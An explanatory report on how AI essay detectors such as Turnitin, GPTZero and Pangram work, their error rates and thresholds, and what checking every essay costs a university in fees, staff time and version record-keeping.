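# AI essay detection in schools: how it works at scale, how often it is wrong, and what follows for students and institutions

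## What is AI essay detection and how does it work?

AI essay detection uses software to estimate whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of student work. These models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A detector scores the finished essay and flags it as probably AI-written if the score passes a set threshold. Schools and universities mostly use a few commercial detectors. Turnitin, which has sold plagiarism checking since the late 1990s, includes AI detection in the reports it sends to teachers. GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai are newer companies that became known for detection.

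AI detection and plagiarism checking rely on different kinds of evidence, though they are easy to confuse because Turnitin sells both and shows both results in one report. A plagiarism checker compares an essay with a database of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, and lists the passages that match. A teacher can compare the essay with the matching source to see whether the student copied, quoted or simply used a common phrase, and the student can use the same two texts to argue their case.

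An AI detector usually has no original text to compare an essay with, because a chatbot composes each answer afresh. It has to infer where the essay came from using only the wording. Turnitin describes its similarity score and its AI percentage as completely independent, so an essay can match nothing in the database and still score 100% for AI, or the reverse. The two reports can look similar on screen because both highlight passages in the essay. A highlight in the similarity report points to a source, whereas a highlight in the AI report marks sentences to which a statistical model gave a high score.

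### How schools came to use detectors

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Edward Tian, then an undergraduate at Princeton, put GPTZero online in January 2023, and people used it about 30,000 times in the first week. OpenAI released its own detector early that year and withdrew it within months because it was not accurate enough. Turnitin's detector followed in April 2023 and probably did more than any other to bring detection into ordinary classrooms, since thousands of institutions already sent their students' essays to the company. Turnitin's *What is AI writing detection?* gives an early tally of more than 250 million submissions reviewed, of which the software rated 8.4 million, or about 3.4%, as at least 80% AI writing. Nobody knows how many of those 8.4 million an AI model actually wrote.

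Demand for AI essay detection arose because chatbots can do students' homework. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a paragraph explaining the theme of a short story. Teachers used to read such a paragraph for signs that the student had read the story and thought about it, but a chatbot can now write an organized and accurate one for a student who has done neither.

In December 2023, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital civil rights and civil liberties nonprofit, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 460 US public school teachers of grades 6 to 12. Education Week (2024) reported that 59% of the teachers believed their students were using generative AI for school, and more than eight in ten said their school had a policy on it. The center's survey on the 2024–25 school year found that 86% of students had used AI and half had used it for school-related reasons, according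 to its press release. In the same school year, more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*.

That last figure counts teachers who used a detector, whether or not their school bought one. NPR found that districts from Utah to Alabama pay for detectors, as does Broward County, Florida, which has more than 230,000 students. It also found a Maryland teacher who had used one even though the district doesn't buy detectors and advises staff against relying on them. Some of the 40% are therefore using a tool that their school has neither chosen nor tested.

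### Measuring how predictable the words are

Early detectors relied on how predictable a text is to a language model. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and when it writes, it mostly picks likely words. A detector of this kind runs a student's essay through a language model and records the probability the model gave to each word the student used. (Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the method is the same.) GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". The word "assistant" is a very likely continuation, while "detector" is an unlikely one and so counts as a small sign of a human writer.

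Perplexity boils these probabilities down to a single number:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first scored word given everything before it, p₂ is the same probability for the second, and n is the number of words scored. Software normally computes this with logarithms, as exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ), because the product of several hundred small probabilities is too tiny for a computer to store accurately.

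In the sentence "The storm knocked out the power", a model might give the five words after the opening "The" these invented probabilities: 0.02 for "storm", 0.05 for "knocked", 0.5 for "out", 0.5 for "the" and 0.8 for "power". Their product is 0.0002, and raising it to the power of −1/5 gives a perplexity of about 5.5. This means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely words. If the last word were "accordionist" instead, with a probability of 0.00001, perplexity would rise nearly tenfold, to about 53. In a 500-word essay, the same substitution would raise perplexity by only about 2%, which is why these methods need a fair amount of text to produce stable scores.

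Burstiness measures how much perplexity varies across an essay. In the early version of GPTZero, according to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), it was the standard deviation of the perplexities of the individual sentences. For example, four sentences with perplexities of 20, 22, 19 and 21 have a standard deviation of about 1, while four with perplexities of 12, 65, 30 and 90 have a standard deviation of about 30. People tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while a language model applies the same rule for choosing words throughout, so low perplexity together with low burstiness pointed towards AI. GPTZero suggested, as a very rough guide, that an essay with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not to have a human author. It combined perplexity and burstiness with several other features of the document.

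Researchers built several variations on this idea. GLTR, from 2019, sorts each word by its rank in the model's list of predictions (top 10, top 100, top 1,000 or lower) and classifies the text by how many words fall into each group. DetectGPT replaces some of the words and measures how much the text's probability changes, on the theory that edits affect human and AI text by different amounts. Binoculars compares the outputs of two language models to correct for the effect of the assignment. An essay about an unusual subject contains many words that a model rates as improbable if it was not given the question, even when a chatbot that was given the question wrote the essay.

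The predictability approach has two weaknesses that changing the threshold cannot fix. One is that text can be predictable for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Language models learn from very large collections of text and nearly memorize what appears there often. Pangram says this is why perplexity-based detectors classify the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It appears so often in training data that a model gives nearly every word in it a high probability. The same thing can happen to less famous work. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch offers the presence of text in training data as a possible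 explanation. A student's unpublished essay won't be flagged for this reason, but it can still be flagged because its prose is plain and conventional.

The other weakness is that the detector usually measures predictability with a different model from the one that wrote the text. ChatGPT's makers do not release its internal probabilities, so early GPTZero used a version of the much smaller and older GPT-2 instead. Text that is highly predictable for ChatGPT might be fairly unpredictable for GPT-2. The gap has widened as chatbots have improved, and the freely available detectors of this type now do badly. In a test by GPTZero's staff, one of them, Binoculars, caught only about 42% of AI-written essays with its threshold set to flag 1% of human-written ones.

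GPTZero says that it stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, and Turnitin says that it did not program its current model to look for either. Epoch AI, a research group that compared three detectors in 2026, still describes GPTZero as relying on both, but the company's own statement is the better source on this point. A student who contests a flag by arguing that detectors merely flag predictable writing may therefore be attacking a method that the detector no longer uses.

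### Training a classifier on pairs of texts

The main commercial detectors today are trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort things into categories. A detector's makers show it many texts marked "human" or "AI" and gradually adjust it until its answers agree with the labels. They do not tell it what to look for. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of how a company does this, though the product has changed since.

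Pangram began with a pool of about 28 million documents that it could be confident people had written, because they dated from 2021 or earlier. For each human text, the company generated an AI counterpart, which it calls a synthetic mirror. For a student essay, it asked a language model to suggest a good title, and then to write a new essay with that title and of about the same length. Because the two texts matched in subject and length, the remaining differences were mostly in how a person and a model write. Without this matching, the classifier might have treated typical chatbot topics or lengths as signs of AI authorship. The company also removed giveaways such as an opening line announcing "Sure, here is an essay".

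Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples of each kind of writing, and even a million examples in total did not raise it above 98%. Most pairs were so easy to tell apart that, once the network had learned to separate them, thousands more taught it almost nothing. The few human texts it got wrong were too small a share of the training data to have much effect.

The remedy was hard-negative mining. A "negative" here is a human text, and a hard one is a human text that the classifier mistakes for AI. The procedure runs as follows:

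1. Train a first version of the classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the much larger pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags.
3. Generate an AI mirror for each of these.
4. Add the wrongly flagged texts and their mirrors to the training set, and train again.
5. Repeat until a new round brings no improvement.

Each round focuses training on the human writing that looks most like AI. Emi and Spero tested the effect on about four million human documents they had kept out of the process. The share wrongly flagged as AI fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall and from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia articles.

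The pool held 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for a round of mining, so any improvement on student essays came indirectly, from what the classifier learned on other kinds of writing. The report is inconsistent about whether there was any improvement. Its table shows the false positive rate on student writing falling from 0.75% to 0.04%, but its text says that performance there did not change.

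GPTZero works along similar lines. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, describe a training collection that includes 16 million news documents and 234,000 essays. They also show how such training can go wrong. In one public dataset, the human-written scientific papers were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI versions were tidy. A classifier trained on that dataset could score very well by learning these formatting differences, but it would be useless on real essays and could mistake a neat human-written one for AI writing. The company looks for such shortcuts with statistical checks and by hand. It also lets users dispute results, which helps it find the types of writing where the detector fails.

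It is hard to say exactly which features a trained classifier relies on. Callison-Burch lists some likely cues, including the word "delve", frequent dashes, ideas grouped in threes, sentences that open with "notably" or "crucially", and questions that the writer immediately answers. He adds that detectors weigh patterns across the whole piece, so no single habit determines the result. Turnitin concedes that it may not always be possible to explain an individual prediction feature by feature. GPTZero has a function that estimates how much each sentence contributed to the result. In a test on 100 documents, the AI score dropped when researchers removed the sentences the function had picked out. The function can show a teacher which sentences raised the score, but it cannot show that a chatbot wrote them.

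### Watermarks

Watermarking is a different method because the AI model adds a signal to the text as it writes. In the best-known scheme, which Emi and Spero summarize, the company that runs the model secretly marks part of the vocabulary as "green" and nudges the model to choose green words more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the list can count the green words. If half of all words are green, a person writing 200 words without knowing the list should use about 100 green ones, give or take 7 or so, and a text with 140 would be very hard to attribute to chance. This is much stronger evidence than a judgement about style, but a school can obtain it only if the company embeds a watermark and gives others a way to check for it. Google watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot, but this doesn't help identify essays from models without a watermark,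 several of which are free to download. Paraphrasing the text with a second model can also remove the signal. The absence of a watermark therefore proves very little, and the detectors that schools buy still have to work from the wording.

### From passages to a percentage

A detector can process only a limited amount of text at once, so GPTZero cuts longer essays into consecutive passages, scores each one, and combines the scores into a result for the whole document. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as possible methods, without saying which one the product uses. The choice can change the result greatly. If the classifier puts the probability of AI authorship at 0.95 for an essay's introduction, 0.10 for the middle and 0.15 for the end, the average is 0.40, the median is 0.15 and the maximum is 0.95. GPTZero then adjusts the combined result, which brings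 it closer to the error rates the company has observed and reduces false positives.

Turnitin used to split essays into overlapping segments of a few hundred words to assess each sentence in context. In October 2026 it redesigned its English detector. The model now gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels the sentence as AI if the score is above a threshold. The teacher sees the percentage of sentences with that label. Headings, lists, references, tables and formulas do not count, and an English essay needs at least 300 words of ordinary prose to get a result.

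An essay with 40 qualifying sentences, 12 of them above the threshold, would score 30%. If only 7 were above it, the share would be 17.5%, but the teacher would see an asterisk instead of a number because Turnitin hides results from 1% to 19% to reduce the risk of false positives. The company also warns that results for short documents tend to be all or nothing, so a few hundred words of mixed origin may be labelled entirely AI-generated.

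Other products report similar-looking numbers that mean different things. GPTZero calculates the probabilities that a document is "human", "AI" or "mixed", and applies the most probable label. One subcategory of its "AI" label covers text that a person wrote and an AI model then polished, so a correct "AI" label does not necessarily mean that a chatbot composed the essay. Pangram reports what fractions of a document are human, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Originality.ai gives a label and its confidence in that label.

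The "mixed" category exists because a single percentage is ambiguous. As Adam and colleagues point out, a result of "50% AI" from a detector with only two categories could mean that a machine certainly wrote half of the document, or that there is a 50% chance a machine wrote all of it. A score of 30% is ambiguous in the same way. From Turnitin, it means that 30% of the sentences that counted were above the threshold, but it doesn't show how far above. From GPTZero, a 30% probability means that a human author is more likely than an AI one, which Tian told NPR is true of any score under 50%. The Maryland teacher mentioned earlier lowered a student's grade over a result of 30.76%.

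A score of "30% AI" does not mean a 30% chance that the student cheated, on either reading. Cheating means breaking a rule, and the software does not take into account the rules of the course, which may allow AI for translation or grammar correction. Even as an estimate of authorship alone, the score depends on the texts the company used to train and adjust its detector. The probability that a flagged essay is AI-written also depends on the base rate, the share of submitted essays that are AI-written, which can vary a good deal between classes.

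### Error rates and the threshold

A detector can go wrong in two ways, and each needs its own measure. Imagine 100 essays, of which people wrote 80 and AI models wrote 20, and a detector with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Written by AI | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags, here 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. The detection rate is the share of AI-written essays that it flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%; it misses the other two. People wrote 2 of the 20 flagged essays, so 10% of the flags are wrong. This figure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but it is a share of all flagged essays, not of all human-written essays, and it cannot be calculated from a supplier's "2.5%" alone.

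The detection rate and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold, the score needed to flag an essay. In the example, raising the threshold might clear both honest students but reduce the number of AI essays caught from 18 to 14. Lowering it might catch all 20 but also flag six or seven honest students. Any detector can reach a high detection rate if its false positives are ignored, so Emi and Spero set the threshold of each product they could adjust to flag exactly 1% of human texts before comparing how much AI text each one caught.

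Companies that sell detectors to schools generally set the threshold high and accept that they will miss some AI writing. Turnitin aims to flag fewer than 1% of fully human documents, and before each new release it tests the model on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. It acknowledges that, as a result, a document it rates as 50% AI could contain as much as 65%. The aim applies to documents that score above 20%, so one threshold determines whether a sentence counts as AI and another determines whether the teacher sees a number. Teachers then add their own thresholds. John Grady, who teaches language and literature at Shaker Heights High School in Ohio, told NPR that he puts every essay through GPTZero and looks further only when the result is above 50%.

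Published error rates depend partly on which verdicts the tester counts as a flag, and in particular on whether "mixed" counts. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison used passages that were either wholly human or wholly AI, and treated "mixed" as a wrong answer for both. Under that rule, Pangram missed 10.1% of the AI passages that imitated a particular author's style. If Epoch had counted "mixed" as a detection, the miss rate would have been 6.1%.

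## What does it take to check every essay soon after it is handed in?

AI detectors usually run on the supplier's servers rather than on a school's own computers. Students upload essays to the learning management system, the online platform where they hand in work and teachers mark it, and the platform sends the supplier a copy. A result comes back within seconds or minutes, before anyone marks the essay. At each of several steps between the upload and the result, an essay can end up with no score, or a misleading one, for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

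At a hypothetical university, 10,000 students each submit ten essays of about 1,500 words a year, which makes 100,000 essays to check. The busiest hour is the last one before a shared deadline, when 5,000 essays arrive.

### From the uploaded file to plain text

Some essays get no AI score for administrative reasons. Turnitin produces AI reports only for institutions that license a product called Originality, according to Turnitin's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?*. An essay submitted before an administrator turned on detection also has no AI report, and someone has to resubmit it to get one.

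The software then has to extract the text from the file. Turnitin's AI detection works on Word (.docx), PDF, plain text and rich text files under 100 MB, according to *Using the AI Writing Report*, the company's current guide for teachers. Southern Cross University's *Turnitin submission limitations and file types* lists more formats for the plagiarism check, including OpenOffice and HTML. An OpenOffice essay can therefore get a similarity score but no AI score. Turnitin rejects PDFs with no selectable text, such as scans that are only images of the page. Pangram returns an error when it cannot extract valid text from a file, according to *Inference API*, its guide for programmers.

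A badly extracted PDF is harder to notice than these failures, which leave a visible gap. PDF files mostly record where characters sit on the page, so extraction can drop a footer into the middle of a sentence or run two columns together, and the detector then scores a garbled version of the essay. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) recommends plain text or Word files over PDFs for this reason. Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report* advises teachers to have the whole class submit in one format. Requiring .docx files would cost the university almost nothing and would also deal with most scanned essays.

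### What the detector should ignore

An essay file includes text that isn't the student's own prose, such as headings, quotations and the reference list. Turnitin does not count headings or references, but until August 2023 a bug occasionally highlighted bibliography entries as AI writing, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*.

GPTZero began to ignore headings only in August 2026, with version 4.8b. In *A New Dawn of More Meaningful AI Text Detection*, Adam describes an AI-written text that the previous version labelled "mixed" with its headings and "human" without them. The new version labels it AI either way. Adam adds that such reversals were very rare and that the company had to search a large dataset to find them. That release still counted reference lists, which GPTZero plans to exclude later.

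Pangram leaves more of the cleaning to the user. Masrour and colleagues advise removing headers, footers and the assignment's instructions before the check. They also warn that bullet points, reference sections and dense equations are more prone to false positives than other writing. The documentation for the later version 4.1 puts reference sections out of scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). A teacher checking one essay can delete the reference list in seconds, but a university checking 100,000 essays a year would need a script to do it, and would have to make sure the script didn't also delete parts of the essay itself, such as the conclusion.

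Turnitin's guide for teachers does not mention quotations, so teachers should check whether any highlighted sentences are quotations before drawing conclusions from the score.

Some assignments are unsuitable for AI detection. Turnitin says its model does not reliably detect AI writing in poetry, scripts, code, bullet points, tables or annotated bibliographies. GPTZero (2026) warns that its classifier sometimes flags highly procedural text as AI-generated and suggests using it on the more descriptive parts. A computer science report made up of code and numbered steps might therefore get almost no usable result from Turnitin and a false flag from GPTZero, so the university would do better to exempt such work.

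### Length and language

Short texts contain too little evidence for a detector to judge who wrote them. Masrour (2025), in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, gives the example of "delve", which appeared nearly 15 times more often in AI writing than in human writing in the company's data. People use the word too, and a few surrounding words are not enough to show whether a person or an AI wrote it. Pangram therefore requires at least 50 words. GPTZero's minimum is 250 characters, or roughly 40 words, according to MSPoweruser's *GPTZero Review*, an older trade review. GPTZero says its results are most accurate for whole documents, less accurate for paragraphs and least accurate for single sentences.

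Turnitin raised its minimum submission length from 150 words to 300 within two months of launching its AI detector, because longer texts gave more accurate results, as THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported. For nine days in December 2023, a bug let the software score shorter submissions, and Turnitin later said that those scores were likely to be less accurate. The maximum is 30,000 words, which rules out many doctoral theses.

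Turnitin now covers English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, German, Dutch and Turkish. At the start of 2026 it covered only the first three, and Yuan Ze University (2026) in Taiwan told its staff that the software did not support documents in mixed languages, which could affect a literature essay that quotes long passages in the original language. Turnitin looks for paraphrased and disguised AI text only in English, so a low score on a Spanish essay is weaker evidence of human authorship than the same score on an English one. According to Thomas in *What is the best AI detector for multilingual detection?*, GPTZero's newer multilingual model covers nine languages. A university that teaches in several languages may be able to check only the essays written in languages its supplier supports.

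### Scoring 5,000 essays in an hour

Five thousand essays in an hour is about 1.4 a second, which is a light load for this kind of service. GPTZero accepts 30,000 requests an hour, or 8.3 a second, on every subscription plan, according to its *What is the rate limit?* (2025). If half of the 5,000 essays came in the last ten minutes, the rate would rise to 4.2 a second, about half GPTZero's limit. Pangram also takes essays in batches of up to 1,000 billing units, where a unit is a block of up to 1,000 words. A 1,500-word essay uses two units, so ten batches would hold 5,000 essays of that length.

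A service with plenty of capacity can still take a while to return each result. Turnitin says that a report can take several minutes. Pangram queues essays and promises no fixed time for batches, because the wait depends on the number and length of the essays and how busy its system is. Pangram's *Python package* describes a ready-made program for connecting to the service, which by default waits up to 300 seconds for uploaded files before timing out. If every essay took the full 300 seconds, about 420 of the university's essays would be in progress at any moment during the busy hour (1.39 a second × 300 seconds), and the last result would arrive five minutes after the deadline.

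Few teachers start marking essays as soon as they are handed in, so a wait of several minutes for the check does no harm. For most courses, checking essays overnight would be soon enough. Speed matters more if the school lets students see their results and revise before the deadline.

An outage at the deadline is a bigger risk. At GPTZero's limit, a backlog of 5,000 essays would take ten minutes to clear once service resumed, if the university's software had kept the files and resubmitted them automatically. Turnitin advises resubmitting an essay after a processing error, which is impractical when thousands of essays fail at once. Checks can also stop because an account has run out of credit, which is one of the errors Pangram lists.

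The university can limit the harm when a detector fails with two rules. The learning management system should record the time of upload as the time of submission, so that no student is marked late because a supplier's server was down. An essay without a result should stay marked "not checked", because a blank recorded as zero would look as if the detector had found no AI writing.

### What the teacher sees

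In Canvas, a widely used learning management system, Turnitin's result appears as a percentage, an asterisk or two dashes, which teachers can easily misread. A result of 0% means that the detector ran and labelled nothing as AI, while an asterisk means a low score that Turnitin hides. Two dashes mean that Turnitin did not check the essay, for instance because it was too short or in an unsupported language, according to the University of Wisconsin–Superior's guide *Canvas*. Reports from before July 2024 may still show a number below 20% instead of an asterisk.

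GPTZero gives each label a confidence level of high, medium or low. GPTZero's *For Developers* puts error rates below 1% when confidence is high. Pangram 3.3 scores each passage from 0 to 1 and treats scores up to 0.25 as human, scores from 0.75 as AI, and those in between as light or moderate AI assistance.

The teacher then has to read the highlighted passages, rule out quotations and standard phrases, compare the essay with the student's earlier work and perhaps ask to see drafts. Turnitin says its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and GPTZero says schools should not use its results to punish students. Both products work as intended only if someone has time for this review.

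### Fees and staff time

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, estimated what detection costs. The two economists at the University of Chicago ran three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages, from news stories to novels, and on AI counterparts from four language models. They then converted each supplier's fee into a cost per success:

Cost per correctly flagged AI text = fee per text ÷ (1 − miss rate)

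The averages were $0.0228 for Pangram, $0.0416 for Originality.ai and $0.0575 for GPTZero. These are almost the same as the fees, because the detectors missed few of the AI texts.

A school would pay more than this for each AI essay it found, because the formula counts only the fees for AI texts and the school also pays to check honest essays. Also dividing by the base rate, the share of essays that are AI-written, accounts for those extra fees. Pangram's two cents becomes about 15 cents per AI essay found if 15% of essays are AI-written, and about 46 cents if only 5% are.

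At the study's average fees, checking all 100,000 essays would cost about $2,300 with Pangram and $5,700 with GPTZero. Fees rise with length, and many of the study's passages were shorter than a university essay, with averages ranging from about 80 words for product reviews to 970 for novels. Tripling the fees to allow for longer essays gives roughly $6,800 and $17,000. These fees cover direct access by software, and a campus licence may cost more or less. Turnitin negotiates its price with each institution and publishes no price list.

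Staff time costs far more. The table shows how many hours a year the university's staff would spend reviewing flagged essays at three flag rates and three review times. The review times are assumptions, but half an hour seems reasonable for reading the report, looking at the student's earlier work and writing a short note.

| Essays flagged | Flags a year | Hours at 10 minutes each | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours at 60 minutes each |
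|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 833 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 15% | 15,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 18% | 18,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

The higher rates are realistic. In February, Turnitin (2026) announced that its detector had rated about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 as more than 80% AI writing, up from 3% at launch. Teachers also see scores for essays rated between 20% and 80%, which are not included in the 15%.

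At half an hour per review, the university needs between 2,500 and 9,000 hours a year, or roughly one and a half to five and a half full-time staff. If staff time costs $40 an hour, that is $100,000 to $360,000 a year. Even the lower figure is about six times the highest fee estimate above, and neither figure includes the meetings, hearings and appeals that follow when a review ends in an accusation.

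The 5,000 essays handed in during the deadline hour would produce 250 flags if the detector flagged 5% of them, or 900 if it flagged 18%. The detector would finish within minutes, but at half an hour per flag, staff would then need 125 or 450 hours to review the results. For 60 teachers, that is about two or seven and a half hours each, on top of marking.

The bottleneck is therefore human review, which faster software would not speed up. The university could raise the threshold and miss more AI essays, check only some assignments, or pay for the extra hours. If it does none of these, teachers will probably skip some reviews, and an unexamined flag may lead directly to an accusation.

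A university can find out its flag rate in advance by scanning work that students have already submitted. GPTZero (2025) offers a dashboard, built with K16 Solutions, that analyses everything in a learning management system and reports how much of it may be AI-generated, by department or for the whole institution. A university could use these totals to estimate its reviewing load before teachers see any individual student's result.

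### Monitoring while the student writes

All the checks described so far use only the finished essay. Live monitoring runs inside the writing software and records how the essay was written, producing evidence such as drafts and version history instead of an estimate based on wording.

Turnitin sells a product of this kind called Clarity. It lets a teacher play back earlier versions of an essay and highlights pasted text in a report, according to UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity Enhancement*. The university explored the product in the winter and spring terms of 2026 with instructors who chose to take part.

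Authorship, a tool from the writing-assistance company Grammarly, records students' writing in Microsoft Word or Google Docs after they turn it on. It notes which text the student pasted and which came from an AI tool. Students can view the record but not change it, and once they agree to share it, the teacher receives the report with their Canvas submission.

Such a record can show that 600 words were added in a single paste eight minutes before the deadline, which no detector can determine from the finished essay. But if a student reads a chatbot's answer from a phone and types it in, the record will show ordinary typing, although perhaps with suspiciously few revisions. If an honest student drafts in another program and copies the result across, the record will show one large paste. The recording also has to run from the start, because it can't be recreated after an essay is flagged.

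To monitor writing live, the example university would have to get 10,000 students to use particular software for every essay. Watching playbacks also takes staff time, so it makes little sense to watch them all. Playbacks would help most with essays already flagged, where a record of the drafts could settle questions in a few minutes that might otherwise need a meeting.

### Updates and version records

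Detectors change often, and a school may not notice. Turnitin updated its English model in October 2025, in February 2026 and again in October 2026. In its notes on the first two updates, the company says they required no change of settings and altered nothing visible in the report. Old reports keep their scores unless someone resubmits the essay. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) told staff that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it might score differently. A teacher who sees a much higher score on the final version could easily blame the student.

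Pangram's product changes even faster. The company released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026. On 15 May it released 3.3.1, which divides documents of more than 450 words into passages differently, and on 18 May it released 3.3.2, a bug fix that changed fewer than 3% of predictions. At that rate, the results of up to 150 of the university's 5,000 deadline essays could depend on the day they were checked. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next major version in July, and 4.1 was in use by November. Pangram released at least eight versions in about a year, counting from 3.0 in December 2025.

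An update can also change what a score means. When Pangram moved to version 3, it replaced a score for the likelihood of AI authorship with one for the degree of AI assistance. *Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide* (Spero, 2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable. Version 3.3 then rescaled the new score. A university whose own program flagged every passage above 0.5 would have applied a different standard after each change, without anyone deciding to.

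Schools have limited ability to stay on an old version of a detector. Pangram moved its users from 3.0 to 3.1 automatically and switched off version 2 on 1 April 2026. GPTZero can be more flexible, at least through EmpirioLabs, which resells access to it. Customers there can choose a version for each request, but they get the newest by default and an error if they choose one that GPTZero has retired. A school could perhaps keep one version for a term, but not for a whole degree.

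This matters when a student appeals. Suppose that a detector flags an essay in early February and the appeal takes place in May. Running the essay again tests it with a different model, so a new result can neither confirm nor refute the old one. The university should therefore save the following with every flag:

- the file as the student submitted it, and the extracted text if the supplier returns it
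- the score, the highlighted passages and the threshold in force
- the name and version of the detector, and the date and time of the check

The date is worth saving even when the supplier reports a version. Pangram includes a version number with each result, but the examples in its guide show only "3.3", which might not distinguish the three releases of that week in May. Pangram also keeps the results of batch jobs for only 48 hours, so the university has to copy them within that time.

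Jabarian and Imas expect detector accuracy to keep shifting as AI models and tools for disguising AI text change, and they recommend routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. A university can run a small audit itself with a fixed set of essays whose origin it knows, for example 300 that its students wrote before ChatGPT and 300 that staff generated with current chatbots. It runs the same essays through the detector each term and after every announced update, and compares the results with the previous round. Staff should add AI essays from new models as they come out, since detectors may miss these more often.

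Three hundred human essays are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to confirm a supplier's best claims. If the detector flags none of them, the university can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate on similar essays is below 1% (the usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of essays). To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 essays without a single flag. Testing 600 essays with Pangram would cost about $40, even at the tripled rate, so the main burden is again the time needed to assemble the collection and read the results.

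## How accurate are detectors on essays written wholly by a person or wholly by AI?

Detection is easier when a single author, human or AI, wrote the whole text. In tests since 2025, the best commercial detectors labelled well under 1% of wholly human texts as AI and caught nearly all the short passages that chatbots wrote from a plain request. Few of these tests used student coursework, so the evidence there is thinner. In a 2026 test, however, three of four detectors gave low scores to all 40 papers that an AI model had written in full.

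### The 2023 tests

Early detectors did badly in independent tests. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff and seven colleagues (2023) ran 54 documents through 14 detectors between March and May 2023. They judged the tools neither accurate nor reliable because none classified even 80% of the documents correctly. Turnitin scored highest, at 76%.

That figure covers easy and difficult documents together. The researchers prepared nine documents of each of six kinds, 54 in all. Half were wholly human or wholly AI. The researchers wrote nine of these themselves, at about undergraduate level, and ChatGPT wrote the other 18. The other half of the 54 were human texts that software had translated into English, and ChatGPT texts that a person had edited or another program had paraphrased. Turnitin classified 26 of the 27 unaltered documents correctly and gave a partly correct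 verdict on the other, which counted as wrong under the strictest scoring. Counting such verdicts as correct raised Turnitin's overall score from 76% to 81%.

Across all 14 detectors, the false positive rate on the untranslated human texts was 2.4%, or three wrong flags in 126 checks. GPTZero produced all three, each time with the verdict that the text might include parts written by AI. The detectors missed about one in five of the unedited ChatGPT texts, and some tools did much worse. Content at Scale identified no AI texts at all, so its perfect record on human texts doesn't show that it can tell the two apart.

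Turnitin approached the researchers to offer a login, and PlagiarismCheck supplied one on request. Weber-Wulff and colleagues warn that both companies knew the documents were part of a test. The results are also dated, because the ChatGPT texts came from the February 2023 version and GPTZero says it has since dropped the method it used then.

### Fixing the false positive rate first

Jabarian and Imas, the Chicago economists who estimated the cost of detection, ran a much larger test in 2025. They used 1,992 human texts from before 2020, none of them student essays: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every human text.

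With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Depending on which model wrote the AI texts, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of them, GPTZero 0.3% to 2.9% and Originality.ai 2.7% to 37%.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because a score of 0.5 means something different on each product's scale. Jabarian and Imas therefore tested each detector again with the threshold that suited it best in each genre, and the results improved. But they chose those thresholds using the same texts they used to measure the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, and no school could know that in advance. The near-perfect figures from this part of the study are best read as an upper limit on the detectors' accuracy.

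Their more useful idea is the policy cap, which generalizes the method Emi and Spero used when they set detectors to flag 1% of human texts. Before seeing how much AI text each detector would catch, a school decides what share of human texts it is prepared to flag wrongly, say 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that share and compares how many AI texts each one misses.

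The table gives the share of AI texts each detector missed under two caps. The ranges cover the four AI models.

| Detector | Missed at a cap of 0.5% | Missed at a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | over 99% | over 99% |

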